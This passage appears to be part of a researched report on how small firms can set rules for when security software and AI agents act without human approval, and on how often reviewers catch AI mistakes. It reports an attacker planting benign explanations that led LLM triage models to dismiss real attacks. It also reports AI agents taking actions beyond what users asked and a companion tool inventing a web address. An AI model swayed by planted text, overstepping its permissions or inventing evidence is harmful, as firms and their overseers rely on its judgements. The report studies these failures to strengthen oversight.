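| Isolate | Order-processing server | Ask the IT manager | Phone the on-call administrator, then the managing director | 15 minutes each; then isolate only if two detection methods agree | IT manager |
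| End sessions, force a new password | Employee's account | Act at once | Act at once | None needed | No undo; the employee signs in again |
| Disable | Administrator's account, except one emergency account | Ask another administrator | Act at once | 10 minutes, then disable | IT manager |
| Block | Address with no contact before today | Act at once | Act at once | None needed | Any administrator |
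| Block | Address the firm already uses | Ask any administrator | Hold until morning | One working hour, then refuse | Any administrator |
| Quarantine | Suspicious email | Act at once | Act at once | None needed | Any administrator |
| Delete permanently | Suspicious email | Ask the IT manager | Hold until morning | One working day, then refuse | Nobody |

The rule for laptops changes at 6 p.m. because the threshold changes then. If a firm's product can't apply different rules by time of day, the firm should use the night rule for laptops at all hours.

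In several rows, the action goes ahead if nobody answers, which Elastic advises against. But here the managing director has already agreed in writing that an unanswered request about a laptop leads to isolation, and knows the consequences of a mistake.

The order server's rule requires alerts from two detection methods because a single alert may well fall below the 50% threshold. If only one method raises an alert and nobody answers the phone, the server stays online. The software can still limit the attacker overnight by ending an employee's stolen session and blocking an unfamiliar address.

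The row for administrators' accounts departs from published advice. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a guide for AI agents and SOAR playbooks, requires human approval before software disables an account with administrative privileges. That rule suits a company with approvers on duty all night. This firm's administrators are asleep at night and lose little if their accounts stop working, while an attacker with one of those accounts could take over everything. The IT manager can use the emergency account to undo a mistake.

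The same guide is a good model for writing the trigger behind each row. It requires three conditions before a computer is isolated: a high-confidence EDR alert, a file with more than ten malicious verdicts in Google's threat intelligence service, and a computer that is not on a list of critical servers. The software then tries to connect from a test machine to confirm that the isolation worked. A small firm could copy this structure even if it has to choose simpler triggers.

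### Whether the firm can trust the scores

Critics of the middle position object that its thresholds depend on *p*, which security products estimate badly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues that detectors' confidence scores are usually miscalibrated, so alerts scored at 90% might be real much more or less often than nine times in ten. Statistical correction can help, but it requires someone to compare the scores with what really happened.

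Even a corrected score can become less reliable within weeks. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to classify Windows alerts from a large SOC and another to judge how likely each verdict was to be right. Using two weeks of alerts, they chose a cut-off at which 98.0% of confident "benign" verdicts were correct. On the following week's alerts, only 90.8% were correct, so wrong verdicts rose from one in 50 to about one in 11. When they used a judge without special training, its scores clustered so tightly that no cut-off worked.

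Confident "malicious" verdicts held up much better, falling only from 99.0% to 98.9%. That is reassuring for automatic isolation, which depends on those verdicts, but the verdicts covered only 53% of the malicious alerts. The researchers, who work at CrowdStrike, recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. They had 59,162 alerts for validation alone, far more than a firm of 80 people could collect and label.

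An attacker may also be able to influence the verdict. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and had language models review its alerts. The models removed 90% of the false alarms but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks they reviewed. They dismissed more when the attacker planted a harmless-sounding explanation in the data. Fixed rules about which alerts the model could dismiss helped a great deal. Under these rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in one set of simulations, though it dismissed four in another.

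Huynh and colleagues prefer fixed rules because people can inspect them and test what happens just above and below each limit. A small firm should likewise keep the table outside the AI's control, so that the AI can supply evidence but cannot, for example, classify the order server as a laptop.

The best reply to the calibration objection is that many rows don't need an accurate score. Suppose a product gives an alert a score of 90% when the true chance of an attack is 40%. The error doesn't affect the decision for the laptop at night, because both numbers are far above the 2% threshold, but it reverses the decision for the order server, whose threshold lies between them. Scores are therefore good enough for actions with very low thresholds. When the threshold is near the middle, the firm should ask a person or require a second kind of evidence.

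### Keeping the table current

A table can go out of date within months if the firm replaces its payment provider, moves order processing to a new server or loses an administrator named in it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that SOAR platforms are not "set and forget" tools, and the same is true of the rules behind them. Product changes can also make the table out of date, as Microsoft's did in September 2026.

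Zeltser recommends giving every row an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* recommends a review every quarter or so, and immediately after any automated action that does unintended harm. For this firm, new servers, departing administrators and changes to the security product should also prompt a review.

In a firm with no night shift, a forgotten expiry date could end protection at night without anyone noticing if the software goes back to asking for approval when standing authorisation lapses. It would be safer to remind two people a month before the date, and to keep isolating laptops at night until someone makes a new decision. For an AI agent with permission to delete data, it is better to let the permission lapse by default, because losing it for a few days does little harm.

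The written rule and the software's settings can also diverge. Zeltser wants each row to have either a matching permission setting or a manual check. An administrator could test the most important row once a quarter by setting off a harmless test alert on a spare laptop after 6 p.m. and checking whether the software isolates the laptop.

### Finding the time to write it

The same three people who reset passwords and set up laptops would write this table. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an expensive SOAR platform may sit unused if staff are sceptical or lack the skills to run it. CISA acknowledges that not every state or local government can adopt SOAR immediately, and StateScoop notes that mostly larger, more mature security organisations have it. The low-regret trial's success in state agencies doesn't show that a small firm could build the same thing.

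A small firm doesn't have to build the table itself. The organisers of the state trial planned to offer their tools to the outside IT providers that smaller agencies rely on, and a firm with an MDR service can ask the provider for a first draft. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that record what the firm's AI is already allowed to do. For most small firms, the equivalent is to look up what their EDR product does today, and some will find that it already acts without human approval.

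The firm can then try one new rule at a time. For a month, the software could record which laptops it would have isolated, without isolating any, while an administrator spends a few minutes each morning checking the list. If the rule flags a laptop for running the firm's own password-migration tool, the administrator adds a narrow exclusion before the rule goes live. The trial shows whether the rule would have interrupted ordinary work, though a quiet month is little evidence of how well the software catches attacks.

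If the team has time for only one row, it should be the one for isolating employees' laptops at night. That row has the lower threshold of the two worked cases, requires the least accuracy from the score, and covers the hours when nobody would answer an approval request.

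## Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

An approval gate is worth its delay only if the approver decides better than the software would alone. Approvers can agree to isolate a healthy laptop or refuse to isolate one that is under attack. The thresholds in the previous section assume that approvers never make either mistake. Several experiments have measured how often people make mistakes when they check a computer's decisions.

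### Why people agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for flaws in software, summarises earlier research on this bias in people. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it is an error of omission. An approval gate alone can't prevent either error, and it gives the approver no chance to catch an attack for which the software never sent a request.

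Reviewers miss mistakes partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took effort. Approving an isolation usually takes one click, but a reviewer may need to read logs for ten minutes to refuse it with any confidence.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues define it as occurring when at least one of three measurements exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody looks at, or the fall in an analyst's accuracy during a shift. Tired analysts skim the list by severity and rely too much on the tool's own score, so fatigue makes automation bias worse.

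After enough harmless requests, an approver may start approving them without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Elastic advises checking how often approvers accept proposals before removing an approval gate, but a 98% acceptance rate could mean either that the software is very good or that nobody is reading the requests.

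### How often analysts catch a wrong verdict

The best evidence from security work is a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). It tested the company's own AI agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as phishing. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft staff had reported.

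A control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and had no AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 analysts saw the emails in the same order as the second group but knew nothing about the AI, which let Bono separate the effect of the order from that of the advice.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation. A fake Microsoft 365 email, for example, came with the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack with a safe verdict and one safe email with a malicious verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts also read that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its safe verdicts were correct.

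| Agent's verdict | Agreed after seeing the verdict | Reached the same answer without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Safe, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points, significant |
| Safe, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points, significant |

Wrong "safe" verdicts misled analysts most. Of those who saw such a verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of the analysts who worked without AI.

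Bono argues that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the malicious verdicts. They were not significantly more likely than the control group to call those emails malicious, whether the agent was right or wrong. They also spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails (about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9), which people who approve without reading would have no reason to do. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.

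That argument is plausible, but the trial was too small to settle it. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial compared 56 decisions with 52. By a rough calculation, the agent's wrong verdict could have made analysts anywhere from 13 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to call a safe email malicious.

Reviewers still missed more than half of the false alarms, mainly because the emails were hard to judge. Almost half of the analysts working without AI also thought these emails were malicious. The planted false alarms came from a pool of only five emails, so one or two unusually suspicious ones could have raised both figures.

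The scoring encouraged the same mistake. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a safe one, and their pay depended partly on their score. They could maximize their expected score by calling an email malicious whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. Bono chose these weights because a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm. An approver whose job is to prevent needless disruption would have different incentives and might catch more false alarms.

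The malicious verdicts matter most for an approval gate, because software asks to act only when it suspects an attack. Suppose it sends 100 requests and 80 of them concern real attacks. Approvers who performed like the analysts in the trial would approve about 70 of the 80 and refuse the other 10. Of the 20 false alarms, they would refuse about 9 and approve 11. They would make the right decision about 80 times, no more often than software that acted every time without asking. About half of their refusals would leave a real attack running.

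Approvers improve accuracy much more when the software is often wrong. If only 20 of the 100 requests concerned real attacks, software that always acted would be right 20 times, and the same approvers would be right about 54 times. If the software were right 99 times out of 100, as Microsoft says of its automatic device isolation, the approvers would lower that to about 88. These estimates assume that people judge isolations as they judged emails and don't adjust to the software's reliability. They also count every mistake equally, unlike the decision rule in a later section.

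Bono's main results are about speed and overall accuracy. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and 83% of that gain came from letting the agent close emails it classified as safe, without analyst review. Bono recommends this because analysts tend to agree with the agent's "safe" verdicts. However, 54% of the analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict still caught the attack, so a firm that dropped this review would miss attacks its analysts would have caught.

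The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, also found gains in speed and accuracy. It randomly assigned 148 security staff to investigate two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed sign-ins, either by hand or with Dropzone AI's software. Those with the software finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other, and the association reports that they were 22% and 29% more accurate.

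Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives narrower gaps from the full report, with 97% accuracy against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. Dropzone AI describes the larger figures as accuracy in identifying required actions, so the two sets may measure different things.

Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the association and supported the study, although the association says the company had no influence on the content. On its page about the study, *Beyond the Hype*, the company says the association "partnered with" it and promotes the results as independent data. That interest is a reason for some caution, but the study's design matters more here. Neither the announcement nor Virtualization Review gives results for cases in which the AI was wrong. The study is evidence that good advice helps analysts, but it leaves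 open how often they would catch bad advice.

### What analysts overrule in daily work

Analysts in a working SOC disagreed with an AI quite often, mostly by judging alerts less suspicious than it did. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI companion. The companion collects evidence about an alert, drafts a report and recommends what to do. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets (records of alerts to investigate), and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

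The analysts reused some or all of the companion's text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. They often filed the evidence almost word for word and deleted the last few lines, which proposed an action.

Many of the changes came from local knowledge. The companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 had the same cause, a service that people use to make their own computers reachable from the internet. The traffic looks odd, but the analysts knew that students there use the service all the time. None of the companion's tools contained that information. This supports the argument that people who know an organisation can spot false alarms that software can't, although a written exclusion could have dealt with all fifteen.

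The companion and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the companion called the activity malicious while the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password stealers also use this website, and the alert included a link to background reading about one of them. The companion wrote its report as though that malware were on the computer.

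The other six were judgment calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when its traffic matches a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so the analysts saw nothing left to do.

In another case, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst had to ask where the address came from to find out that it was made up.

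These examples show that experienced analysts can catch an AI's mistakes, but not how often, because nobody independently checked the tickets. The analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, but in Microsoft's trial, wrong "safe" verdicts were the mistakes that swayed analysts most. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion, and using an unofficial tool at their own risk probably made them more careful than they would be with a product their managers had approved.

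People also make mistakes without any AI to mislead them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six sets of real alerts from their own SOC and half an hour to judge them. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause.

All 12 participants recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight could explain it. Eleven correctly called an alert about developers' traffic a false alarm, but only one could say why. Three dismissed genuine traffic to an attacker's server as a false alarm. Afterwards, participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's list of equipment, and they hadn't found it in time.

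An approver can decide correctly from a feeling that something is normal, and for familiar alerts that feeling may be enough. The feeling is less useful when the alert is new to the approver, as a real attack on a small firm is likely to be. It also gives a colleague on the next shift little to check.

### Approval by habit

The most complete figures on routine approval come from AI coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they were accepting 97%. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

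Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used the result to justify making that check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

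Other studies found better but still unimpressive results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved about 40% of those seven.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

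Microsoft's analysts caught 46% of the planted false alarms, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that judging emails was the analysts' whole job during the trial, whereas a permission request interrupts a developer's other work. An isolation request interrupts an administrator in much the same way if it arrives while they are setting up a new employee's laptop.

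### An administrator woken at night

None of these studies tested a generalist administrator woken at night. The security studies used people who investigate alerts for a living, and participants in every study were awake and had set aside time for the task.

An administrator at 3 a.m. could well do worse than full-time SOC analysts, and even they had trouble finding the relevant records in five minutes per case. Administrators handle security alerts only occasionally and may not remember where the console keeps those records. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) offers some evidence from medicine about the effect of time pressure. Pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with advice from an AI. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

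The administrator also has advantages over the people in these experiments. In a firm of 80 people, they may have scheduled the diagnostic job that set off the alert, and they can phone the employee whose laptop is involved. If the software sends one or two requests a week, they won't have handled 50 others that evening. Nobody has measured whether these advantages make up for tiredness and lack of practice, so a firm has no good reason to assume its approver will outperform the analysts in Microsoft's trial.

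### Ways to improve review

Sending fewer requests should help, because Anthropic's testers became less careful as the requests piled up. But Yan's study shows that reducing the number isn't enough. One group of participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, yet the group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who decided on every action.

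The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why protection got worse. Setting nearly every rule to "ask" leaves the same tired people to decide, so the lesson for a small IT team is to remove requests by deciding them in advance, for example with a standing authorisation to isolate laptops at night.

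The evidence in a request makes a large difference to whether reviewers catch mistakes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or refuse actions by AI agents. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later requests approval to send the auditor a file that looks ordinary but contains the full invoice records it copied several steps earlier.

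Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its target | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

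Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Volunteers found both detailed versions considerably more demanding than the short description, and refused slightly more legitimate actions when using them. Twenty extra seconds of reading is worthwhile for a request to isolate a laptop. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether someone can undo the action, which would help an approver who is unsure.

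According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier studies found that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. In Microsoft's trial, the verdict was on the main screen, and the explanation and evidence were in a separate file. Many analysts accepted the planted errors, which had plausible explanations.

An approver therefore needs evidence from the original source. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the companion on just 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks, when it reported its search results only as text. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where it had found each result, which the text-only AI model could not have invented. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 47.9% of tickets. Other changes contributed to this increase, which measures willingness to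 use the companion rather than its accuracy. Still, the increase suggests that analysts wanted something they could check at a glance.

Ideally, the approver should see this evidence and make a provisional decision before seeing the software's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Two recent studies used that order. One, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves and then saw an AI's advice. They switched to a wrong answer at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

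In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts also judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Good advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the 46% in Microsoft's trial, because it covers all 560 assessments, while the 46% counts only cases in which the AI was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much judging first helped.

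An approval request always reveals that the software flagged something as suspicious, but it can present the facts before the software's assessment. For the password stealer, the approver could say whether they recognise the program before seeing a severity score or a recommendation for isolation. Approving and refusing should take equal effort. If only a refusal requires a written reason, a busy administrator has an incentive to approve.

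A firm can also plant test cases, as Microsoft and Anthropic did to measure how careful people were. Neither tested whether regular tests make people more careful. A small team could run two tests a quarter on a spare laptop. One would use the team's own password-migration tool to trigger a request that the approver should refuse, and the other would use a harmless imitation of a password stealer to trigger one they should approve. One of the tests could take place at 3 a.m. if the on-call administrator agrees. As with the software's own trial runs, a few passes prove little. A failure is more informative, because the team can look at the request together and find out what the approver missed.

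## What approval costs in staff time and money

The 15 minutes an administrator spends deciding whether to isolate a laptop cost the firm less than $20. Having an administrator ready to decide at 3 a.m. costs far more, because somebody has to be available every night, including the many nights when no request arrives.

### Five people for one seat

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after leave, public holidays, sickness and training, so a firm needs about five people to staff one position around the clock.

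US wage data show what this staff time costs. The median security analyst earned $129,180 a year in May 2025, and the median network and systems administrator earned $99,130, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) puts the average cost of a full-time private-sector worker at $54.00 per hour worked, including $36.97 in wages and $4.40 in paid leave. An annual salary already includes paid leave, so the full cost is about 1.3 times the salary.

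On that basis, five analysts cost about $840,000 a year and five administrators about $640,000. These figures are rough because the 1.3 is an average across all occupations and the totals leave out recruitment, equipment and any extra pay for night shifts.

A firm with three administrators needs fewer new people, because it already has someone at work during the day. If the three stagger their hours to cover 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, 118 hours a week are left to cover. That takes about 3.5 more people, at $450,000 a year for administrators or $590,000 for analysts. Either would more than double the firm's spending on IT staff, and the new employees might receive one approval request a week.

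Even a team of five is thin, since each person works alone and has nobody to ask for a second opinion. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) reports that respondents most often said a SOC needs ten people, and recommends planning around that number. Staff most often stayed three to five years. If five people each stay for four years, the firm must replace one about every ten months.

In the same survey, 79% of SOCs operated around the clock, although the most common size was two to ten people. The smallest teams can't staff a night shift themselves, so those that offer night cover probably use on-call staff or outside help. Of the 438 respondents who described how they handle monitoring and detection, 168 outsourced at least part of it. Crowley (2026) notes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that organisations often have another company do their monitoring outside office hours. The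 respondents to both surveys work in security, so the 79% doesn't show how many ordinary small firms have anyone monitoring at night.

### Cheaper ways to cover the night

The table compares the options for the invented firm with 80 employees and three IT staff. The two MDR rows differ in whether the provider needs the firm's consent before it acts.

| Arrangement | Extra cost per year | Hours of cover | Likely time to an answer | Burden on IT staff |
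|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours only | None | 50 a week | Minutes by day; up to 14 hours overnight or 62 over a weekend | Interruptions to other work |
| On-call rota of three | About $19,000 | 168 a week | Perhaps 10 to 30 minutes at night, if the phone wakes them | Each is on call for about 170 hours a month |
| Staffed seat at nights and weekends | $450,000 to $590,000 | 168 a week | Minutes | Regular night shifts for the new staff |
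| MDR that must ask first | The provider's quote | 168 a week for investigation; approval only when a contact answers | The provider's time plus the contact's | Night calls about alerts that the provider considers serious |
| MDR that may act alone | The provider's quote | 168 a week | No answer needed | Checking the provider's actions in the morning |

Approving requests only during office hours adds nothing to the wage bill, but 88% of the ransomware launches Sophos recorded happened outside business hours, when nobody would be at work to approve a response. Daytime approvals take little staff time, since three requests a week at 15 minutes each add up to 39 hours a year, but requests that arrive together have to queue.

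The rota estimate assumes that the firm pays $300 for each week on call and that the person on call handles one hour-long incident a week. A median administrator's hour costs $74, so each night-time decision costs about $370 in total. Isolating a laptop by mistake cost $100 in the earlier example, so even an approver who never made an error would cost more than the wrong isolations they prevented.

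Wrongly isolating the order server, by contrast, cost $20,000, so preventing one such mistake would pay for a year of the rota. The rota is also better value if the person on call deals with failed servers and broken internet connections, because the firm may want someone available for those anyway.

### What being on call does to people

Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, surveyed 157 Dutch employees who could be called in from home. About a fifth were specialists such as engineers and IT staff. Fatigue was not related to the number of hours on call or the number of calls, but employees who found it stressful not to know whether a call would come reported more fatigue and more difficulty doing the work when called.

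The participants were on call for an average of 69 hours a month, and only 7.6% of them, about 12 people, exceeded 168 hours. A rota of three would put every administrator above 168 hours, and because so few participants worked that much, the study is weak evidence that such long hours do no harm. It also questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that tired people may find the uncertainty more stressful.

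Other research also links on-call workers' poor sleep to uncertainty about being called. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* describes earlier findings that these workers sleep worse even on nights when nobody calls, partly because they worry about missing a call. *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* cites reports of the same worry among firefighters and rail workers.

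Better detection removes only part of the burden of an approval gate. More accurate software might reduce the requests from one a week to one a month, but somebody still has to be on call every night. The firm can end on-call duty only by letting the software or an outside provider act without approval.

Being woken also affects the decision. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on sleep inertia, the period of impaired thinking after waking. It can last from a few minutes to two hours, and it tends to be worse when someone wakes between about 3 and 5 a.m., wakes from deep sleep or has slept too little.

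They suggest waiting 30 minutes before doing any critical work, but acknowledge that emergencies don't always allow this. An approver who waited that long would miss LimaCharlie's 10-minute timeout and exceed CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for an attacker to reach a second computer. Their other suggestions include checklists and having someone else check the decision. In a team of three, a second check means waking another administrator, so a short written checklist is more practical. It could cover whether the device is on the list of critical servers, whether anyone had planned maintenance for that night, and who can release the device in the morning. Kovac and colleagues found few tests of such measures in real workplaces.

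Night duty can also contribute to resignations. *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, by Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, studied 35 incident responders and identified high workload, time pressure and lack of management support as factors in burnout. According to *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of what security staff write about burnout online, the same study also found that the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress.

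Half of the 144 leaders polled in Gartner's *How Do Cybersecurity Leaders Address Employee Burnout?* said they had seen cybersecurity employees quit because of burnout. Burnout is the leaders' own explanation for the departures. Their staff also work on security full-time, so the figure may not apply to general administrators who take a call once a week.

A small team has much more to lose from a single resignation, though. If one of the three administrators leaves, the other two are each on call for about 255 hours a month until the firm finds a replacement, who will need time to learn its systems. A larger on-call allowance might not prevent a resignation. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work as the best way to keep SOC staff, and only 14% chose money.

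### What an outside service changes

An MDR provider can afford a night shift because it spreads the cost across many customers. Murray's *Sophos MDR* reports that more than 30,000 organisations use Sophos's service. The service each one gets at 3 a.m. depends heavily on a setting called the threat response mode.

Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, the company's service terms as revised in October 2026, defines the modes:

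- In Authorize, Sophos takes response actions straight away and informs the customer afterwards.
- In Collaborate, Sophos investigates but needs the customer's written consent before it takes a response action. It may still collect evidence without asking.
- An option within Collaborate lets Sophos act as it would in Authorize if it has tried all the customer's contacts and nobody has responded.
- In Notify Only, Sophos investigates and gives advice, and the customer has to carry it out.

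In Authorize mode, the customer reviews actions after the provider has taken them. Collaborate requires the customer's approval first, with an option that lets the provider proceed if the customer doesn't respond in time. Sophos' guide *MDR threat response* says Sophos tries to phone the customer's contacts. It recommends Authorize or Collaborate and advises against staying on Notify Only for long.

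Suppose Sophos's software detects an attacker working by hand on an employee's laptop at 3:00 a.m. Sophos aims to open a case within two minutes and take a first step within another 30, so an analyst might be ready to isolate the laptop at 3:32. In Authorize mode, the analyst isolates it and then phones the firm.

In Collaborate, the analyst has to phone before isolating the laptop. If an administrator answers, reads the evidence and consents in writing, the isolation might happen at 3:50. If both named contacts have silenced their phones, the laptop stays online until the office opens at 8:00, even though the firm has paid for analysts who work all night. With the option switched on, the analyst could isolate the laptop a few minutes after the last unanswered call.

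Sophos's guaranteed response time doesn't cover the customer's part of this delay. For the more expensive MDR Plus, Sophos commits to responding within 60 minutes in 90% of high-severity and critical cases each month. It measures the time from when its staff give the case that severity to when they begin contacting the customer or, in Authorize, begin a response action, whichever comes first. In the example, Sophos would meet its commitment at 3:32 even if the attacker kept working until 8:00.

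Customers agree to make reasonable efforts to acknowledge such contact within an hour. If Sophos and the customer each took the full hour, an attacker would have two hours from when Sophos recognised the case as serious. The two-minute and 30-minute figures are only targets, and the first step may just be collecting evidence.

Less serious cases can wait longer because Sophos reports medium-severity cases by email or in its console and doesn't phone anyone unless it raises the severity. In Collaborate, an action that needs consent could wait until an administrator reads the message the next morning. The option may not help, because it depends on Sophos trying to reach the contacts by phone.

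Collaborate without the option is therefore a poor purchase for a firm with no night shift. Sophos gives the example of an administrator who is on holiday without a laptop, or at home with a sick child, and only has to give permission for Sophos to do the work. This helps during the day or early evening, but only if the administrator sees the call.

Providers measure speed in different ways. Huntress' *Incident Response Automation* gives the company's average as about eight minutes from receiving an alert to sending the customer a report or closing the alert. That average includes alerts that Huntress dismissed, and a report doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has contained the attack. A small firm comparing services should ask how long each provider takes to get from alert to isolation when none of the firm's own staff answers.

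Sophos's service terms don't include a price, so a firm has to ask for a quote. The rota costs the 80-person firm $19,000 a year, or about $20 per employee per month. An MDR quote below that would be cheaper, even without counting the sleep staff lose to the rota. But in Collaborate, the firm may need both the service and the rota, because somebody still has to answer the phone.

### What the provider can't supply

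A provider can respond only on systems that the customer has connected. If a device runs another company's security software and no Sophos program, Sophos can isolate and release it but can't delete a file or stop a program on it. Sophos's analysts can block Microsoft 365 sign-ins or end sessions only after the customer sets up an integration. If a firm connects only its laptops, the provider can't stop an attacker who signs in with a stolen password.

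The provider also knows less about the business. Huntress wants customers to leave response to its own analysts, but it writes that disconnecting the wrong server can shut down a business, and that someone who understands the company's operations has to make that decision. The customer can give the provider a written list of exceptions, but has to keep it up to date.

A single mode for every action also doesn't suit a firm that wants laptops isolated at once but wants a phone call before the provider isolates the order server. Under Sophos' *Taegis MDR Plus Service Description*, which covers another of the company's services, customers can authorise some containment actions in advance, which is closer to standing authorisation. A firm should ask any provider whether it can set different rules for different machines.

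If the provider isolates the wrong machine, the customer bears most of the loss. Under Sophos's terms, customers acknowledge that changes they authorise could interrupt their systems. If Sophos repeatedly misses its guaranteed response time, it credits the customer 5% of the previous billing cycle's fees or $5,000, whichever is less. MDR Plus also includes a warranty for breaches, but neither the credit nor the warranty is designed to repay a web shop for a day offline after a false alarm.

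If a customer refuses Sophos's request to make a change, Sophos accepts no liability for an attack that starts or gets worse as a result. The customer's managing director should read the contract before choosing a mode, because the customer is responsible for the consequences whether it approves or refuses a request.

### Asking the employee who set off the alert

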